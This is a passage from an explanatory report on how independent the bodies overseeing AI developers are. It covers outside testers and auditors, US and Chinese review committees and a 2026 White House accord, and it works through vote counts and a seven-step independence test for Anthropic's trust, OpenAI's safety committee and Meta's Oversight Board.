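According to Quartz, the Oversight Board said in May 2026 that it and Meta were discussing the board's future, including how its model could change to deal with AI governance and accountability, but that it had made no decisions. An expanded board would already have a public nomination route and staff, but it would need people who can judge safety tests. Meta looked for the board's first members among people familiar with free expression, privacy and other questions about online content.

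Outside testing may be an easier place to start than board seats. OpenAI made its November 2026 agreements directly with the four organisations that assess its models, so it had a say in who examined it, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. The assessors publish their findings under their own names, and one that slanted its results would risk its reputation. But even an honest tester that hopes for another agreement next year has a reason to word bad news carefully.

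If Harrow and three rival developers wanted to copy the Gujarat rules, they could each pay a fixed yearly amount into a pool run by an independent manager. The manager would keep a list of qualified testing organisations, draw one at random before each major release, and send its report straight to the developer's safety council. A second organisation, also drawn at random, would repeat a tenth of the tests.

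Harrow's first objection would probably be about confidentiality. The draw might pick a tester that also works for a rival, and Harrow would have to show it an unreleased model. The manager could exclude any organisation that recently had a contract with a competitor, and vet the staff of the others before adding them to the list. Testers could work on Harrow's own computers so that the model never leaves the building. Harrow could also be allowed to reject one tester a year without giving a reason, but allowing it to reject five would let it choose its own tester again.

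Competence is a harder problem, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. A group that is excellent at finding security flaws may know little about biology. The manager could hold a separate draw for each subject, but if only two organisations qualify in biology, Harrow will get to know both well. With such a short list, the fixed fee and the repeated tests protect against favouritism better than the draw does.

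The greatest danger for council seats may be that the company wins over the nominators, because outside nomination would then make a friendly choice look independent. If Harrow gave a university $20 million for a new laboratory, the dean could avoid nominating a known critic without anyone mentioning the council. A professional society might have members who work at Harrow or want to.

Using several nominating bodies of different kinds makes it harder for Harrow to influence the pool of candidates. If five organisations each name four candidates and a draw picks from all 20, winning over one organisation affects only a fifth of the pool. The bodies should publish how much money they receive from Harrow, and any that gets more than a small share of its income from the company should lose its right to nominate. Someone other than Harrow has to apply that rule, and the outside trustee who already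 holds the members' fees would be a sensible choice.

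## Membership rules set by governments

A government can set the qualifications for a seat and let the organisation choose, or it can appoint the members itself. California and Delaware, for example, barred the chair of OpenAI's safety committee from sitting on the company's board. A law is harder for an organisation to change than its own rules. Harrow could promise to ignore nominators that depend on its money, then change the rule when it wanted a particular candidate.

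### Review boards for research on people

In the United States, researchers who study people with federal funding usually need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that their university or hospital normally runs. According to *IRB membership* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), each board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds. The Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History* lists three further requirements:

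- at least one member is a scientist
- at least one is a nonscientist
- at least one has no affiliation with the institution

The unaffiliated member also can't be a close relative of anyone who works there. The institution chooses all the members, including this one.

One person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider, so a board could legally consist of four of a university's own scientists and a local lawyer. The nonscientist can also be an employee, such as a hospital's chaplain, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classifies members by their training, background and occupation.

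Under the quorum rule, a board can meet if a majority of its members are present, including a nonscientist, according to *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. The unaffiliated member does not have to attend. If the nonscientist is a chaplain affiliated with the institution, the board can approve a study with no outsider present.

The institution's officials may overrule the board's approval of a study, but not its refusal. The rule does not cover a developer's decision to release an AI model.

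### China's ethics committees

China requires organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences, including companies and universities, to set up an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive ethical areas. Ten government and scientific bodies issued these general rules in 2023, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

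| | US research review board | Chinese ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Five | Seven |
| Backgrounds | A scientist and a nonscientist | Experts in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics and law |
| Outsiders | At least one | Members from other organisations, with no number given |
| Term | No limit | Up to five years, renewable |
| Quorum | A majority, including a nonscientist | Five, including members from the required categories |
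| Votes for approval | A majority of those present | Two-thirds of those present |

The Chinese rules also require a committee to have members of different genders. They do not specify who appoints the members, so a company can presumably choose its own. The company must register the committee's composition on a national platform within 30 days and update the entry when members change. Officials can penalise a company for obstructing a review or starting a project without the required approval.

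In April 2026, ten Chinese agencies issued separate rules for AI, which took effect immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. An AI company's ethics committee must now include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members from these fields must attend a full review. The new rules are less clear than the 2023 rules that someone from another organisation must attend.

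A company without a suitable committee can hire an outside "service centre" to do the review. Government departments supervise these centres, and the industry ministry began a pilot scheme in May, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. A company with a choice of centres may prefer the one that approves projects most readily, much as Gujarat's factories could choose lenient auditors.

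For some projects, approval by the company's committee is only the first step. The company must also apply to a government department, which sets up a panel of at least five experts. This applies to three types of AI system:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk

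Members of the company's committee cannot sit on the panel that checks their work. Two-thirds of the panel must agree on its opinion, and the committee must base its final decision on that opinion. A company may be able to skip the panel's review if the project already needs a registration or licence that covers ethics. That exception could apply to many public chatbots, because the rules specifically mention generative AI services.

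The panel is more independent of the company than the committee is, but officials choose its members and may want it to consider more than safety. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes an earlier draft of the AI rules as protecting both human lives and the "Communist Party-led social order". An expert who thought a system was safe but politically awkward might hesitate to say so.

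### How much one outsider can change

Researchers have difficulty measuring whether a single outside member changes a board's decisions. Every US research review board must have one, so they cannot simply compare boards with and without one. Coles and colleagues' results for independent directors are little help because they concern dismissing a chief executive, which is very different from reviewing a study.

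One vote rarely decides the outcome. For example, on a board of four insiders and one outsider where approval needs three votes, the outsider's vote matters only if the insiders split 2–2. If each insider independently has a 90% chance of approving a project, that happens about 5% of the time.

Now suppose a seven-member committee has six insiders and one outsider, and approval needs two-thirds of the votes, or five. The outsider's vote decides the result when exactly four insiders approve, which happens about 10% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because real colleagues influence one another. Still, requiring more votes for approval can give an outsider more power without adding a second outsider.

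An outsider can also change a decision by asking a question nobody else has thought of, and procedural rights can help them do so. In China, the chair can send a low-risk project to as few as two members for a quick review. If one of them has doubts, the project must go through the full procedure.

Harrow could copy this by letting any one member of its safety council call a full meeting before a release. One member could then delay a decision but not block it indefinitely. The rule should also require the outsider to be present when the council votes, because Harrow could otherwise schedule the meeting for a day when she is abroad.

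### The White House accord

The American rules for AI companies are much weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

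Each company that signed agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

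The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems. These commitments do not give the committee the power to approve or block a release.

The companies choose both the auditor and the committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The four commitments use the word "independent" but set no test for it, such as a ban on owning shares or a minimum time since working for the company.

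The same promise could therefore produce very different committees. Mark Zuckerberg's votes let him choose Meta's directors, and the board picks its independent committee from among them. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, and the company's trust chose the two known members for their board seats. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so it is unclear whether it counts as a committee of the company's own board.

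The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as corporate self-policing. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent committee might face a case for deceiving consumers or investors, but the case would punish the false claim without requiring the company to set one up.

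Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy and recommend how to oversee AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who said people wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027, and is considering whether companies should have to report incidents to the government. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Democrats in Congress who doubted that a task force could replace enforceable rules.

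The task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The White House statement appears in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
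| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies agreed to hire an auditor but will only "aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company could miss the meeting date without breaking its commitment. OpenAI might argue that its November agreements with four outside assessors already meet the auditor requirement, although assessing a model differs from checking whether the company's controls work.

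Even a vague promise may be useful because employees and journalists can now ask each company who is on its committee and when it last met. But a company can satisfy the accord with a committee of the chief executive's friends. Requiring each company to publish who proposed each member would fix much of this problem without a government appointing anyone.

### Auditors under state law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law requires leading AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to cause mass casualties. From 2028, each must also hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. A company that first qualifies after that gets 90 days before the requirement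 applies.

The developer chooses the auditor, but the law limits the choice. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the main conditions. The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

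As in Gujarat, the auditor still depends on the developer for repeat business. Suppose Harrow pays a firm $2 million for its 2028 audit, and the firm reports that Harrow skipped a safety test. Harrow has to pay the full fee, but it can hire a different firm for 2029. Publishing the reports at least lets the public see the switch. A better rule would give each auditor a single contract for several years, which Harrow could end early only if the state agreed.

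In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, followed in September. SB 813's 2025 draft would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405's would have created a state register of AI auditors. The final texts may differ from these drafts, so a developer in California would need to check them for rules on who can be an auditor and who selects one.

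An auditor does a different job from a member of an oversight body. Suppose Harrow's published plan promises to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. An auditor checks whether Harrow ran those tests last year and reports it if Harrow didn't, but cannot stop the next release. A member of Harrow's safety council votes on whether a new model may be released.

The auditor also judges Harrow against its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. A council member can object that the plan is too weak, but may need an auditor to find out whether staff are following it.

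Developers should let the safety council choose the auditor. Similarly, at US listed companies, a committee of independent directors, not management, hires the firm that audits the accounts. Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor, and a developer could leave the choice to its council. This would help only if management didn't choose the council.

The Illinois law may also make directors less dependent on executives to pass on bad news. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must let employees raise concerns anonymously and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. However, three months is a long time to wait for a warning about a model already in testing.

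### Homeland Security's AI board

Government appointment can still leave industry with a large share of the seats. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*. A list published by Federal News Network also includes Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Of the 22 original members, 13 ran large companies. The others included civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

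*Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) contains the Department of Homeland Security's rules for the board. The secretary appointed members to two-year terms, renewable twice, and could dismiss them at any time. The board could only give advice, and the secretary exempted it from the federal law that normally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings.

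Everyone on the board except the secretary was a "representative" member. Representative members speak for a group with an interest in the subject, and federal conflict-of-interest rules for temporary government employees don't apply to them. So Altman was not expected to be neutral about OpenAI.

The board's job was to help airlines, power companies and others use AI safely, and the people who built the technology had useful knowledge for that. The board was not meant to provide independent oversight, and it would have been a poor choice for deciding whether OpenAI should release a model. A government that wants neutral overseers has to write rules against ties to industry, just as a company does.

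The government could dismiss the board's members, just as Harrow's chief executive could dismiss members of its council. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees. The memo contained the phrase "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The AI board's members had served less than nine months of their two-year terms. In March the department announced that it would close the board.

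A former adviser to two of the department's committees predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the replacement members would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear. The AI board never got replacement members, so the prediction cannot be tested there.

Trump said in September 2026 that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any candidates or explain how it would work. If he creates it, its members' ability to oppose the companies or the White House will depend on the rules on conflicts of interest and removal. Without a ban on industry ties, he could give all ten seats to AI executives, and if he can remove members at will, he could replace any who disagreed with him.

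## How to test a board's independence, with worked examples

An outsider can test much of an oversight body's independence from public documents, including the company's certificate of incorporation, bylaws, investor filings, agreements with governments and press announcements. Delaware sells copies of certificates, and one of Anthropic's cost about $60. The documents show how free the members are to refuse the company, but not whether they would have the courage to do so.

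The test has seven steps:

1. List the decisions the body can make, copying the exact verbs from its rules.
2. Trace each seat to whoever nominated the holder, whoever approved the choice and whoever can remove the holder.
3. Count the votes with every seat filled, then again with vacancies, recusals and tie-breaks.
4. Check the members' money, jobs and other ties.
5. Find out who can overrule the body, change its rules, stop its funding or abolish it.
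6. Check what information members receive and whether they may publish their conclusions.
7. Look for a decision that cost the company something.

The tester should record the source document and date for each answer, and whether the answer is confirmed, inferred or unknown. For example, Anthropic announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the company's board, so his entry is confirmed. Anthropic (2026) did not say who had appointed Chris Liddell, another director, so his entry is inferred by elimination.

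### What the body can decide

Schuett and colleagues divide a board's responsibilities into its purpose, rights and duties. Only the rights belong in the first step. If Harrow AI's charter says that its safety council "promotes responsible development", that clause gives the council a purpose but no power.

People describing the same body may use different verbs for its powers. O'Brien wrote that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had the authority to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told him that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request has force only if someone must obey it, but OpenAI's published rules do allow the SSC to halt a release. "Halt" therefore goes on the list, with a note that the contract defining this power is unpublished.

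Anthropic's trust has far fewer powers. It chooses and removes directors, and it also gives advice, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. A company spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, even once it had chosen most of the board. Testing Anthropic therefore requires testing both the trustees and the directors they choose.

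### Counting the votes on Anthropic's board

Before the listing, the trust had four of the seven board seats, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held the others. With Jay Kreps's seat empty, the trust's three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

Loops found that the certificate then in force gave the chief executive a tie-break. In an earlier version, from March 2025, the tie-break is a second vote. He loses that vote when he has a conflict of interest, but keeps his ordinary one.

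The table assumes that the trust's directors all vote one way and everyone else votes the other way.

| Situation | Trust's directors | Other directors | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
| One trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | The other directors, by Dario Amodei's second vote |
| All seats filled, but one trust director recuses himself | 3 | 3 | The other directors, by the same second vote |
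| One trust seat empty, and the motion is to dismiss Amodei, who votes | 3 | 3 | Amodei keeps his job, because a tied motion fails |
| The same motion, but Amodei leaves the room | 3 | 2 | The trust's directors |

Filling the empty seat would therefore restore the trust's majority, but only by one seat. If Narasimhan recused himself from a vote on a contract with Novartis, the company he runs, a full board would be left with three directors chosen by the trust and three others.

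Directors may not vote in blocs. TheWrap expected the trust's appointees to remember who had nominated them and why, but the appointees also have duties to stockholders. Razavi might also agree with them about a dangerous model. The bloc count is useful as a worst case because it shows how many other directors the appointees would need to persuade. With a seat empty, they need to persuade one of the three others.

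The basic count has not changed since the listing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms that the trust's single share elects four of the seven directors. The founders' votes now decide the other three seats, so a full board would split 4–3, or 3–3 if one of the trust's seats were vacant.

It is still unconfirmed whether the trustees have filled Kreps's seat and whether the new certificate keeps the tie-break. The tie-break matters most if the seat is still empty, because the board could then split 3–3. Without a tie-break, a tied motion would fail, so the outcome would depend on how the motion was worded. A tie would block the release if the motion was to approve it, but allow the release if the motion was to delay it. A tester should therefore look for a rule on who drafts the motion.

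The count shows who would win a dispute on the board, but it doesn't help if management can release a model without asking the directors.

### Who chose Anthropic's trustees

At the last public count, in autumn 2026, Anthropic had four trustees. The company's board chose Neil Buddy Shah in 2023. Fellow trustees chose Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs under the trust's succession rule. The company therefore originally chose one of the four trustees, compared with all five at the start. If a simple majority is enough, the three newer trustees can elect a director without Shah's vote.

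The calculation uses the published rule because a company can praise a new trustee in an announcement without saying who voted. Examining the people who made each choice is also useful.

| New trustee | Trustees in office beforehand | Of these, chosen by Anthropic's board |
|---|---|---|
| Fontaine, 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | 3 of 3 |
| Cuéllar, January 2026 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Fontaine | 3 of 4 |
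| Bernanke, July 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 1 of 3 |
| Stubbs, October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 1 of 3 |

Fontaine counts as the trustees' choice, but Anthropic had chosen every trustee who could vote for him. Bernanke and Stubbs are further from Anthropic's original selection. "Three of the four" therefore exaggerates how far the trust had moved from the company by the time Fontaine joined, though this doesn't make his own judgement less independent.

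Because the trustees consult Anthropic before they choose, the tester should enter "fellow trustees" under approval and "unknown" under nomination.

An even number of trustees can also deadlock. If they split two to two on removing a director, the director would presumably stay, unless the unpublished trust agreement contains a tie-break.

### How much OpenAI's two bodies overlap

The useful measure of the SSC's independence is the share of its members who also sit on the commercial company's board. Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman do, Kolter doesn't, and Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026, is only a board observer.

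| | Before Christiano joined | After he joined |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 4 | 5 |
| Members who are company directors | 3 | 3 |
| Overlap | 75% | 60% |
| Votes needed for a simple majority | 3 | 3 |
| Company directors the other members must persuade | 2 | 1 |

The overlap fell by only 15 percentage points, but the last row changed more. Before September, Kolter needed the support of two of the three company directors to win a vote. He and Christiano together now need only one. The three company directors can still approve a release without either of them.

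The whole Foundation board matters too, because it chooses the committee. Before Christiano joined, nine of its ten directors (90%) also sat on the company's board. Now nine of eleven (82%) do.

These are the best figures from public rosters, but the committee's roster is less certain than the two boards'. O'Brien's November 2025 article said that the three members besides Kolter "also sit on the OpenAI board", but it named only Nakasone and didn't specify which of the two boards. OpenAI's list of company directors shows which board it was, but not whether all four earlier members are still on the committee. If one of the company directors had left the committee without an announcement, the overlap would be two of four, and the company directors could no longer win a vote by themselves.

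A tester should therefore recalculate whenever a name changes and state which voting rule the calculation assumes. The SSC's voting rule is not public. If approval needed four votes out of five, Kolter and Christiano could together block a release, and the 60% figure would look much less worrying.

### Following the money

The fourth step should cover both the overseers and the people who choose them. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, but the seven founders, who control the general vote, together own about 10% of the company. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their holdings at nearly $150 billion at the offering price. The founders agreed not to sell their remaining shares for up to a year after the listing, so a delay that hurt the share price in 2027 could cost them money before they could sell.

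A company's financial commitments can put pressure on directors even if they own no shares in it. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the commitments due within twelve months alone.

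Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover those twelve months almost twice, so it could survive delaying a model. But a director asked to approve a delay would know that the company still had to pay its bills, some of them to its own shareholders. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price.

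Personal ties take longer to trace. Liddell used to be Microsoft's chief financial officer, and Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic's private placement. He left that job long ago, so having held it isn't a conflict by itself. A tester would check whether he still owns Microsoft stock and should write "unknown" if the answer isn't in any filing.

At OpenAI, the same kind of search shows that D'Angelo's company, Quora, uses OpenAI's models. Whether Christiano kept any shares from his time as an employee remains an open question. Members of Meta's Oversight Board are paid through a trust, which protects individuals, but all of the trust's money comes from Meta.

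### Who can overrule or abolish the body

This step requires the amendment clauses, which usually come near the end of a certificate or charter. For example, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier Anthropic certificate required approval from at least 75% of the board and a large stockholder vote to change the provisions on the trust's stock.

On a full board of seven, 75% is 5.25, so six directors would have to agree. The three directors outside the trust's control would need the votes of three of the trust's four. If one of the trust's seats were vacant and the rule counted only sitting directors, five votes would be enough, and the other three directors would need only two of the trust's three. A vacancy in a trust seat therefore weakens this protection as well as the trust's ordinary majority.

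According to the text quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could give their part of the approval for a change in two ways. The first required 85% of the general voting power, not counting the trust's own stock, so anyone with more than 15% of those votes could have blocked a change that way. The second required separate votes by holders of the founders' common stock, the first round of preferred stock and the later preferred stock.

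These percentages come from before the listing and may no longer apply. Preferred stock normally converts to ordinary stock when a company lists, so a route that depends on votes by preferred stockholders would have needed rewriting. The tester should get the exact wording from the new certificate and the trust agreement, then redo the calculation, including the founders' ordinary shares and their Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote.

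The answer can also depend on dates. Libnanews reports that once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, and the company takes back the founders' Class F share only after that period ends. The special votes could therefore last about 18 months after the number of eligible founders drops below three.

A majority of the Foundation's directors, probably six of eleven, can replace the SSC's members, but OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority. Meta must normally carry out the Oversight Board's rulings, but it can let the board's funding run out after 2028.

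A charter does not show all the pressure a board may face. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity pressed successfully for his return, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine the same thing happening there. The tester should name the groups whose departure would stop the company from operating and ask whose side they would take in a dispute.

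### Information, publication and costly decisions

A right to request information is weaker than receiving it automatically. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, for example, describes advance notice given to Anthropic's trustees. The tester should record what triggers this notice and how many days it gives. If the trustees learned of an action on Friday and it took effect on Monday, they could hardly find new directors in time.

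This step also covers the board's staff and its contact with employees. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. A board with no analysts must largely trust the company's summaries. Schuett and colleagues add that employees will report problems to a board only if they trust it to protect them. An outsider can check whether the company has announced a channel for such reports, but not whether employees feel safe using it.

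To test whether a board can publish its findings, the tester checks whether its rules require publication, then whether they permit it, then whether they include a confidentiality clause. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) keeps its proceedings confidential. No published rule covers whether Anthropic's trustees may publicly explain a disagreement with the company.

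The last step is to look for evidence that the body made the company give something up. A warning that this could happen is not enough. Anthropic, as NDTV Profit notes, tells investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but it can say this without giving anything up. A shelved product counts only if the body had a part in shelving it, which is why OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is not yet evidence of the SSC's independence.

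If there is no public example of a board stopping a decision, that is weak evidence against its independence, because it may have had no bad decision to stop or may have stopped one in private. If there is still no example after several years and many releases, it is reasonable to doubt the board's independence.

### The three bodies side by side

The table gives the position in December 2026, as far as public documents allow.

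| Check | Anthropic's LTBT | OpenAI's SSC | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Can delay or halt a model's release | Decides whether particular posts stay up |
| Who chooses members | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic. Unknown: who suggests names | The Foundation's board, including Altman | Members vote and trustees appoint. Meta chooses the individual trustees |
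| Who can remove them | Fellow trustees can let a one-year term expire. Unknown: removal during a term | The Foundation's board | The trustees, for breaking the code of conduct |
| Count | The company's board chose one of the four trustees | Three of five members are company directors. Unknown: the voting rule | Unknown: how many current members Meta helped to choose |
| Money and ties | Trustees own no equity, but the directors they choose may | D'Angelo's company is a customer. Unknown: whether Christiano owns shares | Pay cannot depend on rulings, but Meta supplies the money |
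| Who can overrule or abolish it | Large majorities of stockholders. Unknown: the current percentages | The Foundation's board, with notice to California of changes in authority | Meta can stop funding it after 2028 |
| Information | Advance notice of certain actions. Unknown: how many days | The chair sees what company directors see. Unknown: whether it has its own staff | Can ask Meta, which may refuse |
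| Publication | Unknown: whether trustees may publish objections | Keeps its proceedings confidential | Publishes its rulings |
| Costly decision | None is public | Two formal requests for delay. Unknown: which models and for how long | Overturned Meta in 14 of its first 20 cases, usually at little cost |

The Oversight Board's missing count is the easiest to fill in. Its website lists the current members, and its old announcements give the dates they joined. Anyone can count the members who joined while Meta still took part in selection and divide by the total.

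### Why the table has no total score

Ranking the bodies by their total points across the seven steps would hide the failures that matter most. Suppose Harrow's council gets two points out of two on every step except the fifth, where it gets zero because the chief executive can abolish it by email. It scores 12 out of 14. A rival's council gets two points on the fifth step, because only a court can close it, and one on each of the others, for a total of 8. Harrow's council scores 50% higher, even though the chief executive could abolish it the day after it blocked a model.

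A points system would also count the same fact more than once. The Foundation's overlap with OpenAI's company board affects who chooses the SSC, how the committee votes and who can replace its members, so the SSC would lose points in three places for one problem. Changing the weights wouldn't fix this, because people who disagreed about the weights could produce almost any ranking they liked.

Unknown answers are also hard to score. If a tester gives them zero, a strong but secret rule looks the same as no rule. Leaving them out rewards companies for hiding bad news. With two points per step, three unknown answers could move a total by six points out of 14, which is more than the gap between Harrow's council and its rival's.

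The bodies also do different jobs. The Oversight Board would score well for publishing its rulings, but that score would not measure whether anyone could stop a dangerous model. A high score might even make the company less careful, because, as Schuett and colleagues warn, other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board's work.

The table is more useful when a reader picks one decision and looks for the easiest way a company could bypass or outvote the body on it. If Anthropic planned a release for next month, management might not put it to the directors, or might win a tied vote if the trust's seat were still empty and the tie-break still applied. At OpenAI, three company directors could approve the release over the objections of Kolter and Christiano if a simple majority were enough. The Oversight Board would have no say, since its authority covers posts on Meta's platforms.
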